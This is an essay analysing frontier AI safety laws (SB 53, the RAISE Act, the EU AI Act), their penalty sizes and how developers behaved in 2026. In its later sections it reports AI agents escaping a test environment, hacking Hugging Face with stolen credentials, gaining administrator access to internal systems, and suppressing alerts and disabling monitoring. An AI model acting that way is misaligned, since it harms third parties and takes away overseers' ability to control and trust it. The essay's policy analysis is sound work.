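Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). AGORA's database of AI laws has the full text (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The act covers frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

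Only large developers need a framework. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish one that describes how they approach ten matters. These include:

- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards that follow
- how the developer reviews its assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- the use of outside assessors
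- protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft
- risks from the developer's own use of its models, including models that get round its oversight.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision. A framework can therefore satisfy the act without mentioning smaller harms, even common ones.

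Large developers must review the framework at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of what they did to follow the framework. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from models they use internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

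The act also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bans large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their framework. A developer has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, penalises a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The act doesn't define how to count violations, so a developer that skipped the same test for three models might face one penalty or three.

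Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The section does not provide for a court order to stop a release or carry out a missing test, though the act leaves remedies under other laws in place. Paying the $1 million does not end a developer's legal duty to follow its framework. But if nobody can order the missing test, a developer that has already released the model may see the fine as the price of skipping it.

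Frontier developers with smaller revenues must report incidents, publish a short report on each model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty section doesn't apply to them, so these duties carry no fine. Comparing how promptly small and large developers report incidents would be a rough test of what the penalty adds, although the two groups differ in many other ways.

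### How the maximum penalty fell

SB 53 is the successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have penalised developers whose models caused serious harm or posed an imminent risk to the public. The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a repeated offence. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, that would have been $100 million for a first offence and $300 million for a repeated one.

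SB 53's proposed penalties started lower and were later reduced further. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), sets out the tiered penalties in the bill as of July 2025. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody would have cost up to $10,000, though a developer could have avoided the penalty for a first one by correcting it within 30 days. A violation that was either knowing or dangerous, but not both, would have cost up to $100,000. One that was both would have cost up to $1 million the first time and up to $10 million each time after that.

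By September, legislators had replaced the tiers with the single limit of $1 million, according to the committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025). The cut from $10 million therefore affected only developers that knowingly and repeatedly put people in danger. The maximum stayed the same for a first violation of that kind and rose for less serious violations. But an enforcement pyramid is meant to reach repeat offenders, and the final act does not raise the maximum for repeat violations.

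The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. A grace period makes sense for late documents, which a developer can easily put right, but it makes less sense if the developer has released a dangerous model without testing it.

Anthropic supported the bill. It told legislators that SB 53 would formalise what it and several competitors already did, and that without such a law developers might face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. On this argument, the penalty works alongside companies' own motive to be careful, by protecting careful companies from less careful competitors.

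### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to law firm A&O Shearman's briefing *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026), legislators had agreed to changes Hochul wanted, and her office announced maximums of $1 million and $3 million. The maximum for a first violation would then match California's, and the maximum for later ones would be three times as high.

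The signed text also let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction, which a developer can't satisfy by paying. It forbade developers to release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. A developer could have broken that rule while fully following its own safety plan. These terms predate the agreed amendments, which Hochul had modelled on California's law.

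The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* groups Illinois SB 315 with the California and New York laws because all three combine safety frameworks with transparency reports, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and enforcement provisions.

In the European Union, Article 101 of the AI Act sets fines for companies that provide general-purpose AI models and break the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is €15 million, or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year if that turnover was above €500 million.

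LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that only the European Commission enforces these rules. Developers can show that they comply with the act by signing and following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. The code itself is not binding, so developers' legal duty comes from the act rather than from anything they have written.

Some New York legislators already want to go further with a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0. It would impose penalties of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to the news site PYMNTS. A repeat violation that lasted 30 days could cost $90 million. The bill would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years.

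### Federal bills

Congress could override much of this. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require developers to publish frameworks and have independent organisations audit them, with the Department of Commerce overseeing the auditors. For three years, it would also block state laws that regulate AI models rather than the use of AI (ABA Banking Journal, *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum puts the draft's maximum penalty at $1 million a day.

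State attorneys general could still seek penalties from developers under the draft, but the federal government could intervene at any time, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If federal officials often intervened to protect developers, the maximum daily penalty would matter little, because the chance of a penalty (p in Becker's condition) would be close to zero.

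Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. He still thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it would displace so many state laws.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, responded to a later proposal, the FRONTIER Act, by urging Congress to fund more technical expertise at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whether or not the centre has a role in enforcement. In December 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) described the federal government as still relying on workarounds instead of passing laws suited to AI.

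One of Ramzanali and Lenhart's examples shows how much more an order can harm a developer than a fine. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. A developer can't budget for such an order as it can for a fine. But developers and the public can't easily predict when officials will issue one, and legal scholars whom Ramzanali and Lenhart cite consider this way of regulating less transparent and accountable than a statute.

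### Eleven minutes of revenue

In May 2026 Anthropic stated a revenue run rate of $47 billion a year, which is about $129 million a day or $89,000 a minute. The table compares the maximum penalties with that rate.

| Maximum penalty | Where it applies | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | SB 53, each violation; RAISE Act as announced, first violation | 11 minutes |
| $3 million | RAISE Act as announced, later violations | 34 minutes |
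| $10 million | RAISE Act as signed, first violation | 1.9 hours |
| $30 million | RAISE Act as signed, later violations | 5.6 hours |
| $90 million | RAISE Act 2.0, repeat violation lasting 30 days | 17 hours |
| 3 per cent of a year's revenue | Article 101 of the EU AI Act | 11 days |

Under RAISE Act 2.0, a developer of Anthropic's size would pay at most 2.3 per cent of its daily revenue for each day of a repeat violation. A company with annual revenue of just over $500 million, the smallest that California treats as a large developer, would take more than 17 hours to earn $1 million. A fixed $1 million penalty is therefore about 94 times larger relative to revenue for that company than for Anthropic.

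Article 101 bases the maximum fine on a company's turnover in the previous financial year, whereas a run rate projects revenue from a recent period, often a month, over a full year. The two can differ greatly when a company is growing fast. If a developer earned $10 billion last year (an invented figure) and now has a run rate of $47 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million. At its current rate, the developer earns that in a little over two days, compared with about 11 days if the fine were the same percentage of its run rate.

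Revenue is also only a rough guide to the gain from a breach, which the penalty has to outweigh. Suppose a developer with a $47 billion run rate has promised six weeks of outside testing for each new model, but would like to release the next one after two. It expects that model to add 5 per cent to its revenue, or about $6.4 million a day. (Apart from the run rate, these numbers are invented.) Waiting the extra four weeks would cost it about $180 million in delayed sales.

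California's maximum penalty for that violation is less than 1 per cent of the gain, even if the Attorney General is certain to discover it. If New York counted the violation as lasting for the four missing weeks, RAISE Act 2.0 would allow a penalty of $28 million for a first offence and $84 million for a repeat, both less than the $180 million gain. Article 101 could make the violation unprofitable. With turnover of $47 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.4 billion, and a one-in-five chance of paying it would cost the developer $282 million on average. With last year's turnover at only $10 billion, the same chance would cost it $60 million on average, so it would still gain from releasing early.

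The American penalties are too small to do much through money alone. Their effect depends on developers not wanting a state to sue them publicly for breaking a safety promise, and on staff who would object to breaking it. Publicity improved compliance with workplace safety rules, so this pressure is not negligible. But incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymous totals. The public may learn of a violation only if the Attorney General sues, a journalist finds out or an employee speaks up.

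### The incentive to promise less

Instead of keeping or breaking its promise, the developer in the example can change its framework to promise "appropriate" outside testing and then release the model after two weeks. It would have to publish and justify the change, but SB 53 allows 30 days to do so, so on a literal reading the public might not see the new wording until after the model is released. As long as the developer tells the truth about what it did, it probably has not violated its framework and owes no penalty.

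Under any law that penalises developers for breaking their own safety plans, a developer can lower its risk of a penalty by promising less. A competitor that promised only "appropriate" testing could release every model after two weeks without breaking its commitment, while the developer that made a specific promise would risk a penalty.

Larger penalties make this incentive stronger. Suppose a framework contains 40 specific commitments, and the developer has a 2 per cent chance of accidentally breaking each one in a given year. It can then expect 0.8 accidental violations a year. If the state discovered every violation, SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million each would make the expected cost up to $800,000 a year, and deleting half the commitments would save up to $400,000. Under RAISE Act 2.0, if each violation lasted 30 days before anyone noticed it, the expected cost would be $24 million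 a year at the first-offence rate, and deleting half would save $12 million.

A company with revenues of $47 billion is unlikely to rewrite its safety policy to save $400,000. The penalty in SB 53 is too small to force careful behaviour, but it also gives developers little financial reason to weaken their frameworks. Their lawyers may worry more about the lawsuit itself, or about a later case in which victims cite the broken promise as evidence of negligence. Either worry would lead them to remove specific commitments, however small the fine.

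Developers also have reasons to keep their commitments specific. Customers and employees may value specific commitments, and critics will compare each new version with the last. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, claims that developers have nevertheless backslid on their commitments and reinterpreted requirements they had set for themselves. It wants the government to set the standards instead.

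### What stops a framework from becoming too weak

SB 53's main protection is its list of ten matters that every framework must address. The list stops developers from omitting awkward subjects, but it sets no standard for any of them. According to the committee's September analysis, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer that used no outside assessors could presumably say so and still comply.

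SB 53's ban on false statements covers developers that describe safeguards they don't have, but not those that honestly describe weak ones, and vague claims are hard to prove false. Developers must also justify each change to their frameworks publicly, which makes it harder to weaken a framework quietly. The act protects employees who work on safety risks from punishment for reporting violations or serious dangers, and large developers must share anonymous internal complaints with their directors every quarter. These employees are probably the state's best source of information about whether a developer follows its framework, because the act doesn't provide for routine inspections.

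Legislators removed two stronger protections before they passed the bill. The July version required developers to describe their procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to undergo annual audits by independent firms. The auditors would have reported whether each developer had substantially followed its framework, and identified any part that was too unclear for them to tell. The second task was aimed at vague frameworks, but it would not have dealt with weak ones, because auditors can easily check a clear promise to test each model for one afternoon.

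The RAISE Act as signed required developers to describe their testing procedures in detail and record their tests fully enough for outsiders to repeat them. RAISE Act 2.0 would add annual outside audits and require a senior officer to certify the company's filings. Certification could matter more to the officer who signs than the daily fine does. It makes the filings more truthful, but it does not require the company to make stricter commitments.

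A safety duty set by law, rather than by the developer, removes the reward for promising less. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks even if they weaken their own frameworks. The New York bill, as Hochul signed it, worked in the same way because it prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

Such a duty needs someone who can judge whether a developer has reduced a risk enough. Public commenters on the expert report behind SB 53 pointed out that outside evaluation of AI models was still immature, and that evaluators lacked common standards and had trouble getting access to the models. California's legislators had planned to wait until 2030 before requiring audits, to give the auditing industry time to grow.

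## How AI developers have treated safety commitments so far

SB 53's penalty for breaking a safety framework took effect on 1 January 2026, and by mid-November there were no reports that California had imposed one. AI developers have therefore faced the possibility of a fine but have not paid one. During the same months, they were competing hard, several states sued OpenAI, and AI agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' computers, so nobody can isolate the law's effect. Still, some motives explain a particular developer's actions much better than other motives do.

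### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which are plans for improving safeguards, and on Risk Reports about the models.

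The company's reason was competition. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research on the most capable models. A Haifa parent who learned that the teacher was already waiting with another child could reason similarly, because in both cases behaving well takes as much sacrifice as before but achieves less when others don't do the same.

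Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, told Time magazine that without clear thresholds the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Another objection is that a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because that is when a developer has the most to lose by pausing, and Anthropic gave up its promise for those circumstances. Anthropic also has to judge for itself whether its lead is significant, and it has a financial interest in the answer.

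Both sides may be right. A pause by one company might achieve little, and a promise that lapses under competition might not restrain anyone.

SB 53 had taken effect eight weeks before the change, but the timing is weak evidence that the penalty led Anthropic to promise less. Anthropic had revised its policy several times before any law penalised a breach, and it had supported SB 53. Its argument about competitors would also apply without the law. But Anthropic had known since September 2025 that its framework would become enforceable, and its lawyers may well have disliked an open-ended promise to stop work. If so, a possible lawsuit probably worried them more than the $1 million penalty.

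The company originally promised not to develop a model without adequate safeguards, but under the new promise the decision depends partly on what competitors are doing. This looks like the shift from an ethical decision to a business one that Tenbrunsel and Messick found when they introduced a weak sanction. Here, competition seems to have caused the shift, so a study of penalties alone would miss it.

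### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. As a precaution, it treated the model as its first with "High" cyber capability under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. It argued that the framework required extra safeguards for such a model, to stop it from deceiving its developers or otherwise acting against their intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without those safeguards.

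OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and its tests had found no sign that GPT-5.3-Codex could. The tests were indirect because OpenAI had no definitive way to measure that ability. The company told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with the law.

The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no penalty over the release has been reported.

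OpenAI and the Midas Project disagreed about the meaning of a framework that OpenAI had written. OpenAI would owe at most $1 million per violation if a court accepted the Midas Project's reading, and nothing if the court accepted its own. The company clearly faced competition, since Anthropic released a rival model on the same day. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewording the framework before the release, but it did not, which suggests that it either saw no conflict or expected little trouble from one.

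None of this shows that the penalty weakened anyone's motives, because we don't know what OpenAI would have done with the same model a year earlier, when its framework was only a promise. But the law did allow the Midas Project to accuse OpenAI of breaking state law as well as its own policy. That accusation is more embarrassing and more likely to interest journalists, whatever the size of the fine.

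In September, the group made a second accusation, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). This dispute should be much easier to settle than the first, because a regulator can see whether a company has published a document, but needs technical judgement to decide whether a model can work alone for long enough to require a safeguard.

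### Pauses that no fine explains

In July 2026 an OpenAI system escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that about 700 AI agents allegedly took part. Other developers later disclosed that their agents had also escaped.

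In the following months OpenAI paused some of its training more than once and shelved a model it had planned to release. Anthropic suspended some of its security tests and riskier kinds of training. Neither company had paid a fine over the incidents.

The prospect of an SB 53 penalty can't explain this restraint, because in the earlier invented example, a four-week delay to one model cost a large developer about 180 times the maximum penalty. It is also unclear whether a penalty could have been imposed. According to the headline of Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), the act did not cover the July attack. The reported damage was certainly far below the act's threshold for a catastrophe.

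OpenAI may have acted partly on principle. It called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to spend significantly more on responding to misbehaving models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. But a company would say this whether it was acting on principle or protecting its reputation, and OpenAI had other good reasons to stop.

Self-protection was one reason for OpenAI to improve its controls. The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, alleges that swarms of OpenAI's agents had also attacked the company's internal systems and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Most examples of fines and liability so far have involved a company that endangers other people. Here the company was in danger as well, so even managers who cared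 only about profit would have wanted better controls.

Employees were another source of pressure. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI staff who saw "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress would very soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. An AI developer depends on a few researchers whom its competitors would gladly hire, so these researchers' objections should count for more than a battery factory technician's.

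Legal threats were growing too. By early October, California had opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A wider group of states was also pressing the company for answers (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Developers could not know whether this would end in a lawsuit, a new statute or nothing. In the model from the earlier sections, this threat belongs to r, the fear of unspecified consequences, which was probably much larger here than the expected penalty.

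The NIS 10 fine in Haifa may have removed parents' fear of unknown consequences by making clear the worst that could happen. SB 53's penalty apparently did not have this effect on AI developers, who still had to worry about prosecutors using other laws, as well as about Congress and their own customers.

Competition normally discourages developers from pausing. It may have mattered less in 2026 because the two leading developers had both had incidents and held some work back, so each lost less of its competitive position than it would have by stopping alone. This is a guess from the timing, but it fits Anthropic's argument for abandoning its promise to pause. Within a few months, the company restricted some of its work anyway, when the danger was visible and a rival was in the same position.

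These pauses were still much weaker than a duty, because each company decided what to stop and when to start again, and could judge its own safeguards good enough to resume. Relying on this kind of restraint means assuming that the next danger will be as public as the last one and will also hurt the developer.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

In August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). The company had opposed the original law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

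OpenAI would probably not have asked for more duties if penalties had destroyed its own wish to be careful, but the request is not good evidence of conscience either. A stricter law would bind its competitors too, so OpenAI would lose less by taking precautions than if it took them alone. California was also likely to consider changes after the attack with or without OpenAI's help, and a company that takes part early has more influence over the wording. According to Pho, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, was already arguing that it had been a mistake to settle for a narrower law than SB 1047.

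Anthropic had made a similar argument about competitors when it supported SB 53 in 2025. Both companies have now treated a duty that applies to everyone as less burdensome than a promise they keep alone, whatever they think of the duty itself.

### California asks a court for orders as well as money

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that California was the first state to sue over the cyberattacks. The complaint rests on two laws much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with the safety or property of a whole community.

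The complaint's title page cites these two laws and not SB 53. SB 53 could still become relevant, because an unfair-competition claim can rely on the breach of another statute, but the state has not based its case mainly on the act's $1 million penalty.

Some of the allegations nonetheless resemble a breach of a safety framework. The state claims that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, but removed safeguards during experiments and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also claims that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. California is in effect treating a broken safety promise as a way of misleading customers. This approach lets a state enforce public promises that no safety law covers, but it also gives companies another reason to promise less.

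The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. On top of these orders, it wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK.

The penalties could be trivial or enormous, depending on how the court counts violations. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. If it instead found that the company had misled a million customers and counted each one, the total would be $5 billion. (The million is an invented figure.)

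How much profit a court might make OpenAI surrender is just as uncertain. OpenAI sold nothing to Hugging Face, and its gain from careless testing was mainly time and money saved. The sum might be small if the court could trace only what OpenAI had saved on monitoring, but it could exceed any fine in the AI laws if the court included the profits from every model developed in the same way.

Unlike a financial penalty, an injunction would not let OpenAI pay to go on testing as before, and breaking it would be contempt of court. But a judge would first have to decide what safe testing requires, a technical question that SB 53 leaves to the developers. The state also filed its suit four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years, during which the case would work mainly as a threat.

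OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, and said the company would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The complaint about being singled out matters for motives as well as fairness. OpenAI's staff are more likely to see distrust in a lawsuit against their company alone than in a rule for the whole industry, and the state and the company already had little trust in each other. The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted messages. Resentment might explain this, but most companies facing a lawsuit would be careful about what they handed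 over.

Disclosure raises a similar problem. The figure of 80 incidents in the state's complaint came from OpenAI. The Associated Press reports that the state also cited OpenAI's disclosure in October that its agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. According to Reuters, the company had adopted a policy in September of disclosing such incidents even when it wasn't sure they were significant. Another developer reading the complaint might conclude that it is safer to write less down.

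Companies that don't disclose a breakout also risk being found out. Reuters notes that AI companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them. A lower penalty for self-reporting might encourage disclosure, but California has so far given no sign of offering one.

The suit also followed an earlier promise. In October 2025, while OpenAI was reorganising its corporate structure, the state negotiated concessions intended to ensure, among other things, that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). About a year later, the same office accused OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety. If the accusation is true, then after the reorganisation OpenAI did not keep a promise it had made under some legal pressure. A company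 can also claim to have kept a commitment to "prioritise safety" in almost any circumstances.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has said that developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks. If it matters whether people see a penalty as a punishment or a price, this wording is sensible for a prosecutor, because it doesn't suggest that OpenAI may attack other companies as long as it pays $2,500 each time.

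### Florida's suit and a suit against five developers

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, over the dangers of ChatGPT to users and the public. The Florida Attorney General's Office asks the court to bar the company from continuing the disputed practices in the state and to end what the office calls a public nuisance. It also seeks damages, surrender of profits and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The claims include both negligence and strict liability, so a court may have to consider whether OpenAI took enough care and whether it can be liable even if it did.

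Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. A judgment against him would make one of the people who decide how fast OpenAI releases its models pay personally, unless the company or an insurer paid for him. Even if they did, he would still face the public accusation.

In November four non-profit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies together. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the developers have no reliable way to control their systems, and it quotes the developers' own warnings as evidence. One warning, from Anthropic's filing for a share sale, is that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

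This suit seeks an injunction, which is consistent with its argument that the harm could be too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. Suing several competitors at once avoids the complaint that one company is being singled out, and an order binding all of them would remove the fear of falling behind. But the plaintiffs would have to persuade a judge to restrain much of an industry over harm that has mostly not happened yet, which is far harder than proving that one company's agents broke into another's computers.

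An AI executive who warns publicly that the technology could be catastrophic may be sincere, and may help persuade legislators to act, but a plaintiff can later use the warning as evidence that the company knew about the danger. As with incident reports, legal pressure could make companies both more careful and less candid.

### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for AI safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

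This commitment is close to a duty with no payment attached, so there is no fine to crowd out the motive to keep it. The companies had reasons other than principle for signing. Congress was debating compulsory audits, their reputations had suffered over the summer, and refusing the president would have been conspicuous. Each could also expect its main American competitors to take on the same costs.

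The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began in similar conditions, and its early results were disappointing. The accord improves on the early programme by requiring an outside auditor from the beginning. The benefit will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on whether anyone outside the company learns what they find.

It may also help that the companies agreed to the rules themselves, like the voters in Tyran and Feld's experiment. But the voters chose freely, while the companies signed in front of a president who could act against them, so each company has weaker evidence that the others mean to cooperate.

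The accord will be tested when an auditor reports that a company has ignored its own controls. If the company then fixes the problem even though a competitor is about to release a better model, that will be some evidence that companies can keep to an unenforced duty. If all six companies pass their audits, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the controls are good or the auditors are lenient.

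### Looking for crowding out at AI developers

The research on crowding out in the earlier sections covered parents, students, blood donors and hospitals, but not AI developers. The events of 2026 don't show whether the $1 million penalty has changed how people inside these companies think about safety. Those events include a loosened promise, which competition explains at least as well as the law does, and costly restraint, which the penalty can't explain.

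A researcher could start by counting the specific commitments in each version of the developers' frameworks, from before SB 53 became law to the present. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue do not face the penalty, so those that publish frameworks voluntarily could serve as a comparison group. If the large developers removed more of these commitments than the small ones did, that would be some evidence that the penalty leads companies to promise less.

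The comparison would include few developers. With five large and five small ones, there are 252 ways to choose five from the ten, so a perfect separation between the groups could in principle be convincing, as it was with the ten day-care centres. But Gneezy and Rustichini chose which centres to fine at random, while SB 53 selects developers by revenue. Large developers also have the most capable models, the most lawyers and the most to lose from a pause, and any of these could lead them to weaken their promises.

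To measure motives, rather than just count commitments, someone would have to ask the staff who approve releases how they see the decision. They should preferably be asked before their state first collects a penalty and again some months afterwards, because the effect in Haifa took several weeks to appear. If California's first penalty is small, and OpenAI or Anthropic pays it without having to change anything, developers will know how little a violation can cost, which they could only guess at in 2026.
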